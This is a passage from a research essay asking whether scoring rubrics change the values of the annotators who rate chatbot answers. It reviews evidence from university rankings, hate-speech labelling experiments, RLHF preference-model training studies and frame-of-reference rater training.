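Applicants may also use a ranking because they lack time and firsthand knowledge. Kaidesoja argues that many people outside universities, including prospective students, rely on the published tables for part of their decision. An applicant who does so might still want good teaching and believe, perhaps wrongly, that highly ranked schools provide it. The ranking has then changed her belief about where to find quality without changing her idea of quality. Better information should change her choice, but not that of an applicant who wants the rank itself.

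Nguyen's contrasting example suggests where to look for clearer evidence. A future activist for immigration reform wants a well-ranked school because it will give her influence, but she weighs this against how well each school would prepare her for the work. A captured applicant takes the highest-ranked school that admits her. The two would often choose the same school. They would differ when two schools are only a place or two apart, too little to matter to an employer, and the lower-ranked one offers a full scholarship or a much better immigration program. If applicants regularly turned down such offers, it would be hard to explain their choices by incentives.

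The Russell Sage Foundation reports that law school applicants also internalized rankings as expressions of their own abilities and flaws, and often took rejection by a "first-tier" school as a personal failure. They were doing more than using the rankings to save time, but an applicant can conclude that she isn't good enough for a top school without changing her view of what a law school should do for its students.

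Interviews can't settle much of this. Administrators who chase a rank have an obvious reason to say they do it reluctantly. Students who know that the interviewer is studying rankings may talk about rankings more than they think about them, and applicants who post in online discussions may not be typical. Accounts of how people chose before the ranking existed depend on memory. Interviews are also poorly suited to detecting application capture, because an applicant could sincerely say that she wants to serve her community while sorting her options by rank.

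### A ranking with no prize attached

If people pursue a measure that brings them no reward, incentives can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen retells a possible example from *The Seductions of Quantification*, by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into a single number for each country. The committee behind it published the ranking with a long report on the complexity of quality of life and stated clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but most readers ignored the report. Governments around the world became very invested in improving their rank, although a better rank brought no concrete reward. Nguyen concludes that the index had captured entire cultures of government.

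However, governments can have an incentive to raise their ranking even without a prize. Journalists and political opponents are likely to ask awkward questions when a country falls in a well-known table. Most governments also wanted their citizens to live longer, learn more and earn more before anyone published an index, so it's hard to tell whether they are pursuing the index or development itself. There would be better evidence that officials were pursuing the index if they chose a policy for its effect on the index while believing that another would do more good.

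The committee's warning is more directly relevant to annotation. Its members told readers plainly that the number left things out, but this did little to stop people from treating it as the goal. Guidelines for annotators often contain similar advice, such as to use their best judgment in cases the criteria don't cover. If annotators respond like the governments in Merry's account, such advice will do little to limit the rubric's influence.

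### Institutions that dispute their scores

Gerdin and Englund use a case from Sweden to challenge a common assumption in research on rankings, that organizations take their scores as given and conform. In 2012 a national agency graded business administration programs at 26 universities and university colleges, judging them mainly by students' final theses. It rated almost 40% of the programs inadequate, including several at three of the country's most prestigious universities.

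All 26 institutions quickly issued press releases, in which Gerdin and Englund identified 12 tactics for influencing how the public would read the grades. Institutions that had done badly stressed how many others had too. One counted universities with at least one failing program instead of counting programs, which raised the failure rate to 50%. Another said it had received milder criticism than others. Institutions that had done well treated the results as beyond doubt, and some narrowed the comparison until they belonged to a group of two or three. In an interview, someone from a successful department called the focus on theses "very smart."

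People who receive a score can evidently argue about what it means, and their arguments tend to follow their interests. But press releases show what institutions wanted outsiders to believe, and press officers signed about half of these releases. A university could attack its grade in public while reorganizing its teaching to get a better one. Many of the replies also accepted the agency's scale, since a university that calls the criticism it received mild is still judging itself by the agency's criteria.

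Organizations also differ in how much they change. Martins (2005), in *A Model of the Effects of Reputational Rankings on Organizational Change*, proposed that this depends partly on the gap top managers see between their organization's rank and its identity. Some schools have tried to opt out. In 2007, 12 colleges refused to fill in the U.S. News reputation survey, and 19 liberal arts colleges promised not to use the rankings in their advertising. According to Espeland, law deans' early resistance failed because they could not control how applicants chose. In November 2022, Yale and Harvard law schools announced they would stop supplying data to U.S. News, which continued to rank them.

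### Deans, applicants and annotators

Annotators resemble applicants more than deans, because applicants also use someone else's criteria to judge things they didn't make.

| | Deans | Applicants | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure scores | Their own school | Schools they might attend | A chatbot's answers |
| How others score them | By the school's rank | By which schools admit them | By agreement with experts or other annotators |
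| Cost of ignoring the measure | Fewer applicants and donations, perhaps the job | Perhaps a weaker start to a career | Loss of the work |
| How often they apply it | All year | For one large decision | Hundreds of times |
| Personal stake in what they judge | High | High | Low |

The differences in the last two rows have opposite implications. Annotators apply their measure far more often than applicants do, so habits have more chance to form. But annotators don't have to live with the answer they choose, so they have less reason to adopt the rubric's standards as their own. They also have no obvious reason to feel the shame that applicants feel at a rejection when a chatbot's answer scores badly, though they may well feel something similar about their own low agreement rate.

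Self-fulfilling prophecies depend on an audience that sees the scores and reacts to them. Annotators' scores have no public audience, but agreement checks could have a similar effect on a small scale. If each annotator expects the others to follow the rubric, following it is the safest way to agree with them. The resulting high agreement may then look like proof that the rubric describes quality correctly. Like the applicants and employers who follow a ranking they all doubt, annotators could give uniform scores without any change in their values.

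Commensuration applies to annotators more directly, though its strength should depend on the form of the rubric. HelpSteer2's annotators never had to decide how much coherence would make up for a factual error, because the researchers weighted their scores afterwards. Goodale (2023) summarizes Merry's argument that human rights indicators depend on an elaborate and largely hidden process of commensuration. Much the same is true of HelpSteer2, except that the process was hidden from the people who supplied the scores. Annotators with a yes/no checklist make even fewer trade-offs. If practice at trading one quality for another changes people, the effect should be strongest for annotators who see the weights and the total. A checklist could still change what annotators notice, because it directs their attention to the listed items as firmly as other rubrics do.

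The number of measures probably matters too. Half a dozen prominent media outlets rank business schools, and Espeland and Sauder report that these schools have more autonomy than law schools, which have one dominant ranking. Business schools can build their reputation around whichever ranking suits them. In the Law School Ranking Game, by the law professor Jeffrey Stake, users set their own weights. Espeland and Sauder recommend the game and suggest that trying different weights might help students see how easily a ranking changes.

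When annotators move between projects, the rubric weights they work with usually change. A study could compare these annotators with others who work the same hours, at the same pay, under a single rubric. If long exposure to one set of weights causes the change in people, the annotators who switch should change less.

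## How far do instructions change the judgments annotators give during the task?

A rubric has to change how annotators judge while using it before it can change what they value. Researchers can test the first effect fairly easily by giving people different instructions for the same material. In some experiments the instructions removed most of the disagreement, while in others they moved the average rating by a fraction of a point. Nearly all of these experiments end when the task does, so they don't show whether annotators adopted the values behind the instructions or only followed them.

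### Opinions and rules

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two purposes for instructions. In descriptive annotation, researchers want to know what different people believe, so they encourage annotators to give their own opinions. In prescriptive annotation, they want every annotator to apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. Someone studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive data, while a social media company building software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive data. A detailed rubric for chatbot answers is prescriptive. Anthropic's early project, which mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, was closer to descriptive.

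Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines and a request to disregard their own feelings. The control group answered the same question with only a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members.

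| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the descriptive group, chance agreement works out to about 67%, which is high because most labels fell into the same category. Kappa is then (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or about 0.20.

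Random assignment probably gave the three groups much the same mix of opinions at the start. Unless reading the detailed guidelines changed people's minds on the spot, the group that received them must have given matching labels to many posts they would have disagreed about if asked for their own views. Röttger and colleagues didn't ask that group for personal opinions, so the experiment can't rule out such a change. But these annotators had just been setting their feelings aside, as the prompt requested.

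The control group, which was given a short definition, showed no more agreement than the group asked for opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Annotators seem to have filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. A rubric that tells people to reward "clarity" without explaining how to recognize it may leave them about as much room to do the same.

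In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) randomly gave 56 people one of two surveys about 20 German tweets on the European refugee crisis. One survey showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and asked people to apply it. The other asked whether they personally considered each tweet hate speech. Both surveys also asked whether Twitter should ban the tweet and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

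People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for people who did not. If the definition had no effect, a gap this large would arise only about 1% of the time. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. However, the definition came from Twitter's list of prohibited conduct, so people may have read the ban question as asking whether the tweet broke Twitter's rules. The offensiveness ratings better reflect their opinions, and they barely differed between the groups (3.49 and 3.42).

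### The content of a definition

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied the content of definitions separately from their length. They had 354 people in the United States each rate six news articles for four types of bias, on a scale from 1 to 6, using randomly assigned definitions. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that manipulates who seems responsible for an action, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest gap between definitions was only 0.19 points. Longer definitions, which added explanation and examples of the same idea, made a clear difference only for linguistic bias, where they raised ratings by about a quarter of a point.

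Even for linguistic bias, the choice of definition accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. People who used the same definition still disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 (on the same scale as kappa). One reason may be that the statement they rated began "In my opinion." Another is that a longer explanation doesn't necessarily settle borderline cases. Across all four types, longer definitions raised alpha only from 0.35 to 0.40, a much smaller difference than detailed guidelines made for Röttger and colleagues.

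Wessel and colleagues also gave the definitions to four language models. For linguistic bias, the largest gaps in ratings between definitions were 1.1 to 1.5 points for the models and about 0.8 for people. People may have relied more on their own idea of bias or read the definitions less closely.

### Influences nobody intended

Annotators also copy patterns from instructions without being asked to. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written test items for language models. On average, about 73% of the sample items in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant word pattern, as did about 61% of the items workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, about 36% of the samples began with "What is the name," as did about 59% of the workers' questions.

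Some patterns might be natural for the task, so Parmar and colleagues also compared questions that graduate students wrote with and without samples. Of the questions about how long events last, 68% used the phrase "how long" when the instructions contained samples, and 38% did when they didn't. For Quoref's task, 32% of questions followed its pattern with samples and 8% did without. The test had only 10 participants, who wrote items rather than rating them, so the finding applies most directly to annotators who write rubric criteria. If the sample criteria in their guidelines mostly concern missing facts, their own criteria may too. The participants probably copied the samples because those came to mind first. Compliance is a less likely explanation, because the instructions didn't require copying.

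The format of a question can also affect judgments. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. The students rated single answers from 1 to 5, and they also compared pairs of answers to the same request, choosing the better one or saying that neither was better. Each student did both tasks on the same material at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

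When students compared two answers directly, their choices matched the ones implied by their own ratings in only 60% of cases. For example, a student who rates one answer 4 and another 3 should choose the first. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed almost as often (59%). Most mismatches involved a tie in either the ratings or the direct choice, but in about 12% of cases students reversed their preference.

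Some of this must be ordinary inconsistency, but it's hard to say how much because nobody repeated a task in the same format. Still, a study of annotators' values would have to use the same format before and after the rubric work. If it compared early ratings with later choices, it could find many apparent changes of mind in people whose values hadn't changed.

Removing the rubric doesn't leave a pure measure of quality either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 4.73 minutes to score with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare outputs directly. The direct comparisons were better at picking out higher-quality outputs, but the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length.

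People without a rubric may also be trying to guess what the researchers want. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, imagine a project whose only instruction is a generic request for good chatbot outputs. They point out that its annotators could only guess what the researchers intended. Even without a rubric, their answers would not be free judgments. A control group in a study of rubrics would therefore need a prompt that explicitly asks for personal opinions, like the one Röttger and colleagues gave their descriptive group.

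### Teachers who followed a rubric they disliked

The experiments on hate speech and media bias gave different people different instructions. In *Rubrics in the classroom*, Jeong (2015) instead had the same people grade first by their own standards and then by someone else's. Five experienced teachers of English at a Korean university graded 20 short student essays without a rubric and explained each grade. Later, during an interview, they regraded five of the essays with a rubric that Jeong had designed to emphasize ideas over grammar. The rubric also included a criterion that was new to them, the "author's voice."

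The teachers changed 18 of the 25 grades, usually by no more than one step on a six-step scale. Without the rubric, they had mentioned grammar more than anything else. With it, four of the five reported paying more attention to ideas, organization or voice. One teacher, Ben, had given an essay a C+ because its sentences were simple and had errors. He raised it to a B+ after finding some evidence of the author's voice, which he had not credited before, in her account of an argument with her mother.

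Susan, the fifth teacher, had already put ideas first, and the rubric changed how she used the grading scale rather than her priorities. She thought it described its lowest grades more leniently than she would have, so she raised essays she considered a C to a C+.

Several teachers had reservations about the rubric but tried to follow it. Eunice thought it should put more emphasis on vocabulary and sentences, Logan found it too long and complex, and two others wanted separate categories for grammar and mechanics. Susan said she tells students, "It wasn't me who gave you this grade, the rubric did." Jeong cautions that following the rubric doesn't imply that the teachers' own standards had changed. Their complaints support this, since they could still say where they disagreed with it.

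This is good evidence of compliance, but the experiment was small and had no control group. The teachers might have changed some grades on a second reading anyway, and they did the second round with the rubric's designer, who then asked them about it. Two of them said they found it very hard to grade without a rubric and doubted their own judgments, so their own standards may have been less firm than their years of experience suggest.

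Experience may also have made the teachers better at following instructions. Jeong contrasts them with the novice raters in an earlier study by Rezaei and Lovorn. Grammar and spelling still strongly influenced those raters, even though their rubric gave 75% of the weight to organization and content and 10% to mechanics. Giving someone a rubric doesn't guarantee that they will apply it, and it is a separate question whether months of training would also change their private standards.

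### Teaching people to choose by a formula

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), reports the closest experiment in feedback research. To learn what people want from what they choose, developers have to assume a preference model, which is a formula connecting the two. They represent what people want with a reward function, which assigns points to events. Researchers usually look for a preference model that fits people's choices, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to choose the way a given model predicts.

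Their participants played a simple game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. Most moves lose 1 point, hitting a sheep loses 50, and reaching the destination earns 50. After learning the game's rules, participants saw pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and said which they preferred. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules for comparing paths.

By the first rule, a path is as good as its partial return, the points the van collects along it:

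partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

P(path 1 preferred) = σ( partial return of path 1 − partial return of path 2 )

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ is the reward for the second, and so on. σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the formula for training reward models.

The other rule uses regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible play:

regret = sum over all moves of [ V*(position) − Q*(position, move) ]

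P(path 1 preferred) = σ( regret of path 2 − regret of path 1 )

V* is the most points a perfect player can expect from a position, and Q* is the most that player can expect after first making a particular move. When each move has only one possible outcome, regret simplifies to V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)].

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination on a plain road. A perfect player loses 1 point on each of the first five moves and earns 50 on the sixth, for a total of 45. Path 1 goes three moves towards the destination. Its partial return is −3, and the best score from there is 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. Path 2 goes three moves the wrong way but picks up a coin worth 1 point on the third. Its partial return is −2, and the best score from there is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5. Someone who chooses by partial return prefers path 2 with probability σ(1),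 or 73%, while someone who chooses by regret prefers path 1 with probability σ(5), or about 99%.

The two people value coins, moves and arrivals equally and disagree only about how to judge a path. Partial return is a little like a checklist because it measures what a path contains, not whether the van is heading the right way.

### Three ways to steer a choice

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions and tested one of them in a second game. The table shows how often people chose the path each rule favors.

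| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the statistic | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training people to use it | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
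| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first intervention, the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. Each group had about 40 people. Both displays had a clear effect (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time). Developers couldn't do this when training a real model, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn. But the result shows that people readily use a number placed in front of them, as Nguyen's account of metrics suggests they would.

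The training experiment had 10 people in each condition, and each person judged 50 pairs. The two trained groups learned to calculate their statistic, practiced choosing by it with feedback on their mistakes, and received warnings against using the other rule. Both groups moved towards the rule they had learned (again p < 0.01).

In the third intervention, each group of nine people saw a different question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. The researchers also reworded the question in a game with tunnels that sent the van to random places. A question intended to promote a third rule, based on the change in the score a player could expect, instead moved choices significantly towards regret. Small changes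 in wording can evidently affect choices in ways the question writers don't foresee.

Steering people was meant to help an algorithm learn the reward function from their choices. The algorithm learned a better reward function in most comparisons, but not after partial-return training in the original game.

The p-values overstate the strength of the training results. The tests compared hundreds of individual choices, but these came from only 10 people per group, and one person's choices tend to be similar. The researchers also excluded and replaced people who failed a comprehension test or chose a path that ended in the worst outcome over one that didn't. They excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the final groups may have differed in more than their training.

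The groups also answered different questions after training. The partial-return group had to say which path had "the highest score so far," and the regret group had to say which had the highest "biggest possible final score." Only the control group had to say which path it preferred. The trained groups' questions were close to arithmetic, so their answers show that they had learned the calculation and were willing to use it, but not what they would have preferred on their own.

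### Why only one rule carried over to a new game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training would work in unfamiliar material. They trained new groups of 10 in the van game, then had them judge paths in a space game with different scoring. People trained in partial return followed it in the space game far more often than the control group did, but training in regret made no difference.

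The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and people had to learn a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group also rated their ability to work out their statistic at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial-return group. These differences are statistically significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so fatigue alone seems a weak explanation.

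Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the control group's choices already mostly followed regret, which left less room for improvement. The figures fit this explanation well, since untrained people chose the path with less regret 72.9% of the time in the space game, and trained people did so only 75.4% of the time in the van game. With 10 people per group, the study probably would not have detected a gain of two or three points.

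A rubric close to annotators' existing standards may therefore have little visible effect on their judgments, even if they accept it completely. A rubric that conflicts with those standards could have a larger effect, but annotators may also be less inclined to adopt it. The participants' own opinions of the rules support this. When asked how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the regret group in the first training experiment averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. In the new game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. Training had its largest effect on people who, like the Korean teachers, only partly shared the standard they applied.

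### Did the underlying values stay the same?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. If rubrics worked this way on annotators, they could make scores more uniform without changing the annotators' values, which would be reassuring.

In these experiments, though, the researchers supplied the reward function. They told participants what a coin, a roadblock and a sheep were worth, and excluded those who didn't understand. Participants had no earlier view of what a coin was worth for the training to replace. The researchers checked whether the training had merely taught people the scoring better. They argue that if it had, a trained group's choices should have fitted both rules better, but each group's choices fitted its own rule best. The training therefore probably changed how people compared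 paths, but the researchers didn't test whether similar training would change the values people bring to a job.

An unchanged reward function also wouldn't prove that an annotator's values were intact. In application capture, she would still want users to get help, so her reward function would stay the same and only her preference model would change.

The experiment would have been more informative about this if the trained groups had been asked at the end which path they preferred, as the control group was. If they had then gone back to choosing as they had earlier, the training would only have taught them to answer the researchers' question.

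## Do trained assessors absorb the standard they are taught?

Employers and examination boards trained people to score by a shared standard decades before AI developers did. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008) cites a 1948 report that American army officers were better at rating their soldiers after training in the criteria on the military's evaluation scale. Assessors of essays, speech and job performance learn criteria that somebody else wrote, practice on examples and compare their scores with an expert's, much as DeepMind's Sparrow raters did. Their training is therefore a good place to look for evidence that people adopt the standard they are paid to apply.

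### How frame-of-reference training works

Trainers once taught assessors to avoid common errors, such as scoring everyone too generously or letting one overall impression influence every score. Assessors trained this way made fewer of these errors, but their ratings became less accurate. They had learned to produce scores that looked right without learning to recognize good work. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead, in which trainers give assessors an explicit standard for each quality they will score.

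Gorman taught a version of it to undergraduates in small groups. They were to rate videotaped managers, each meeting with Christine, a successful but difficult subordinate who wants permission to fire someone with poor sales. The trainer first read out definitions of five dimensions: analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity. Confrontation, for example, meant being willing to disagree tactfully and stand up for one's beliefs when challenged. The students practiced sorting examples of behavior under these headings.

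The trainer then described what would earn different scores on a 1-to-5 scale. A manager who asked Christine many probing questions and used the sales charts might get a 4 for analysis, and one who didn't know the material and asked nothing specific might get a 2. Next, the students watched and rated a practice tape. The trainer wrote their ratings on a board, told them the expert panel's ratings, and explained the reasons for them. The manager on the tape had refused to sign a termination letter before meeting the employee, but had no plan for that meeting, so the experts gave him 3.0 for decisiveness. A student who had given him a 5 out of admiration for the refusal now knew to use the experts' view instead. The session took about 45 minutes.

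Trainers want assessors to share one idea of good performance and use it when they rate. The theory behind the method also holds that the standard taught in the session replaces the one the assessor had before, as Gorman and Rentsch (2016) explain in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*.

### Greater accuracy and less disagreement

Researchers usually report the effect of training as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. According to Gorman, a 1994 review by Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved the accuracy of ratings by an average d of 0.83. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained assessor would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

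*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review with over four times as many studies and again found that the training works, though the gain depends on how researchers define accuracy. One of the two measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between an assessor's scores and the experts' on each dimension. An assessor who is half a point too harsh with everyone can still get a perfect result, because her scores rise and fall with the experts'.

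"Accurate" here means close to the experts' scores. An assessor who privately thinks the experts give too much weight to confrontation will become more accurate if she keeps that opinion out of her own scores.

Gorman's own experiment suggests how the gain comes about. Of the 144 participants, 73 took the training, while the 71 in the control group heard the definitions of the dimensions and then a general lecture on performance appraisal. Everyone rated the same four managers. The trained students were more accurate on all five measures. The table gives three of the average scores, with standard deviations in parentheses.

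| Manager and dimension | Experts | Trained students | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker man, leadership | 2.7 | 2.2 (0.75) | 2.7 (0.98) |
| Stronger woman, leadership | 4.0 | 3.8 (0.72) | 3.4 (1.02) |
| Weaker man, sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.8 (0.93) | 3.7 (1.06) |

The trained students rated the weaker man too harshly, and the control group's average for his leadership almost exactly matched the experts'. Across all 20 averages, covering four managers on five dimensions, the trained group was closer to the experts in 11 and the control group in 9. But the trained students differed less from one another in all 20. Researchers calculate accuracy separately for each person, so a group can become more accurate largely by having fewer outliers. Much of what the training removed seems to have been individual variation rather than a mistaken standard shared by the untrained students.

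This is what an employer wants from training, but the outliers may have given up their opinions or merely stopped recording them.

### Mapping an assessor's idea of good performance

Scores alone can't show whether training has changed how assessors think, so Gorman also measured their mental models of performance, the organized knowledge they use to interpret what they see. Gorman and Rentsch (2009) later published this experiment in a journal.

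The students read 15 short descriptions of behavior, three for each dimension, and rated how similar the two behaviors were in each of the 105 possible pairs. Three experts did the same. Multidimensional scaling turns ratings like these into a map on which similar behaviors lie close together. Gorman calculated how well a map based on both the experts' ratings and a student's fitted that student's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

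The average fit was 0.87 before training. Afterwards it was 0.90 for the trained students and still 0.87 for the control group. The rise was small, but because students varied so little on this measure, it equals a d of 0.90, and the gap between the groups after training equals a d of 0.72. The fit was already high before training either because untrained students organized the behaviors much as the experts did, or because a five-dimensional map is flexible enough to fit almost anyone's ratings of 15 items.

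A more serious limitation is that the measure records which behaviors people group together, not which ones they approve of. The trainer had just taught the students that correcting others and voicing dissent both count as confrontation, so a student who paid attention should rate them as similar. Someone who admires managers for confronting people could produce the same map as someone who can't stand it.

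The setting also encouraged students to use what they had been told. Before the second round of ratings, the trainer reminded them that they had now learned about rating job performance. The students then took a knowledge test, matching 15 behaviors to the five dimensions. The trained group got 11.9 right on average and the control group 9.9, but the trainer had already gone through examples from the same list with the trained group. The ratings and the test are reasonable ways to check whether a course has taught its content, but they can't show whether the students agree with it.

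### Two weeks later

That experiment took place in a single session. In their later study, Gorman and Rentsch tested people immediately after training and again after two weeks without using what they had learned. Both times, the trained group's ratings and mental models were closer to the experts' than the control group's were. Gorman and Rentsch consider this support for the theory that the taught standard replaces the assessor's own.

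The assessors had gone two weeks without practice, so the trainer's words were no longer fresh in their minds. But people can retain a new standard without losing the old one, just as they can learn a second language and keep their first. To show that the new standard had replaced the old one, researchers would have to ask assessors to judge managers by their own standards and find that the old one no longer influenced their judgments.

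Most of Gorman's original participants (77%) had never rated anyone's job performance, so the session may have given many of them a first standard rather than replacing an existing one. That is closer to the shortcut Nguyen describes for people whose values are still forming.

### What assessors notice

Researchers who study essay and speech scoring often ask assessors to think aloud as they score. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes one such study, by Joe, Harmes and Hickerson (2011), in which eight faculty experts and eight inexperienced undergraduates scored speeches. Both groups had trained on a rubric with 39 features grouped into ten areas of competence.

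At first, the undergraduates focused on the rubric's features more consistently than the experts, who more often noticed things outside it. As the undergraduates gained experience, they focused less and less on those features and increasingly noticed others, such as whether a speaker used note cards or had a memorable thesis statement.

If repeated use led people to absorb a rubric, the undergraduates' attention should have shifted toward the listed features over time. Instead, they seem to have followed the list closely while it was new and then gone back to noticing whatever struck them in a speech. But they may have become so used to the listed features that they stopped mentioning them. Ballard (2017) points out in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* that people who think aloud don't report all their thoughts, and that reporting them can change how they score. The pattern was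 also found in only eight people, so it may not hold for others.

Davis's *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* has the advantage of observing assessors before they learned the rubric. Over about three weeks, 20 experienced English teachers scored recorded answers from the speaking section of the TOEFL, a widely used test of English. In the first session, they used their own criteria and some sample answers with scores. They then studied the rubric, went through samples with explanations, and practiced with feedback after every score, before completing three more scoring sessions. Each of the four sessions included 100 answers, plus 20 that the teachers scored while describing their thoughts.

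The teachers already made usable judgments before they saw the rubric. They were about as consistent, and as similar in severity, as assessors on working language tests usually are. Training brought them closer to one another and to the established scores, while further experience added little. Training also evidently shifted their attention, since they commented more often afterwards on how well speakers developed a topic, probably because the trainers had given specific instructions for judging that.

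Davis suspects that teachers learned much of the standard from the sample answers, not from the wording of the rubric. The more accurate teachers went back to the samples more often. Teachers' scores also correlated slightly with the score they had given the previous speaker, which would be expected if they judged partly by comparing speakers. But a direct test did not support this idea. Teachers were worse at telling two similar answers apart when they heard them as a pair than when they scored them separately, though many said it was hard to keep the first answer in mind.

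If assessors do work from remembered examples, they may learn to recognize a high-scoring response without being able to state the criteria, let alone agreeing with them. The same could be true of annotators who train on examples with known answers.

Davis recorded how the teachers scored before they knew the rubric, which few studies do. But all three later sessions began with a review of the rubric. One more session without it would have shown whether the teachers went back to their own criteria and whether those had changed.

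### Three experts who scored in different ways

Examiners sometimes say they want assessors to internalize the rubric. In 1984, Edward White wrote that training sessions should help assessors do this, so that they score quickly and accurately and only occasionally need to look at the rubric. DeRemer (1998) disputes that assessors internalize it, in *Writing Assessment*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University.

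Her three participants, Pat, Tom and Kathy, were highly trained assessors. They taught eighth-grade English and trained other teachers throughout Vermont to use the state's writing rubric. The rubric has five criteria (purpose, organization, details, voice and tone, and grammar) and four levels, from "Rarely" to "Extensively." Each teacher scored the same 24 pieces of student writing on all five criteria while thinking aloud, for a total of 360 scores.

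DeRemer found that the teachers arrived at these scores in three ways. Sometimes they compared levels in the rubric until they found wording that fitted their response to the text. Sometimes they analyzed the text first and then gave a score without considering alternatives. In 161 cases they gave a score straight away, based on a general impression, and found reasons afterwards. They changed their minds about only three of those scores. Any two teachers rarely took the same approach to the same criterion in the same text, and no pair did so more than 30% of the time.

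One boy wrote a letter introducing himself, explaining why he liked to draw, what he liked to eat and why he enjoyed his teacher Pat's class. Pat immediately gave his details the second-highest level because there were lots of them. Kathy found the same details random. She hesitated between the two lowest levels and chose the higher, partly because randomness might be his style. Overall, pairs of teachers gave exactly the same score between 37% and 43% of the time. Random scores spread evenly across the four levels would match 25% of the time.

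White and DeRemer use "internalize" to mean knowing a rubric well enough to apply it directly. An assessor could do this without adopting the rubric as their own standard, and vice versa. Kathy had to keep consulting the rubric but may have agreed with every line of it. Pat's quick scores are harder to interpret, because an assessor who has absorbed a rubric and one who ignores it might both score at a glance. The reason she gave suggests that she was relying on something else, since under the rubric details should be elaborated and appropriate, not just numerous. But she also knew the boy, and may have given him credit for more than was on the page.

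Three people can't represent assessors in general. These three also worked without the benchmark essays that normally accompany the Vermont rubric, and DeRemer acknowledges that they might have agreed more if they had used them. Still, years of using and teaching one rubric had not given them the same idea of good writing, or at least not one they applied in the same way.

### Learning a standard and agreeing with it

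Research on job performance seems to show that assessors absorb a standard within an hour, while research on essays suggests that they may not absorb it in years. The difference is partly due to whom the researchers studied. Gorman's students were mostly beginners, while DeRemer's and Davis's teachers had formed their own habits of judgment long before they were studied. Beginners may converge quickly on whatever standard they are given, while experienced people fit a new rubric around the judgments they already make. Joe and colleagues' undergraduates don't fit this explanation well, because they were beginners who drifted away from their rubric.

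The two fields also have opposite strengths. Gorman assigned people to training at random, so the training almost certainly caused the differences between the groups, but the tests covered only what the trainer had taught. DeRemer and Davis recorded how assessors reasoned, which gives a better idea of what kind of change took place, but had no untrained group for comparison. Together, their results are consistent with the view that training gives assessors a common way of scoring but may well leave their own standards in place.

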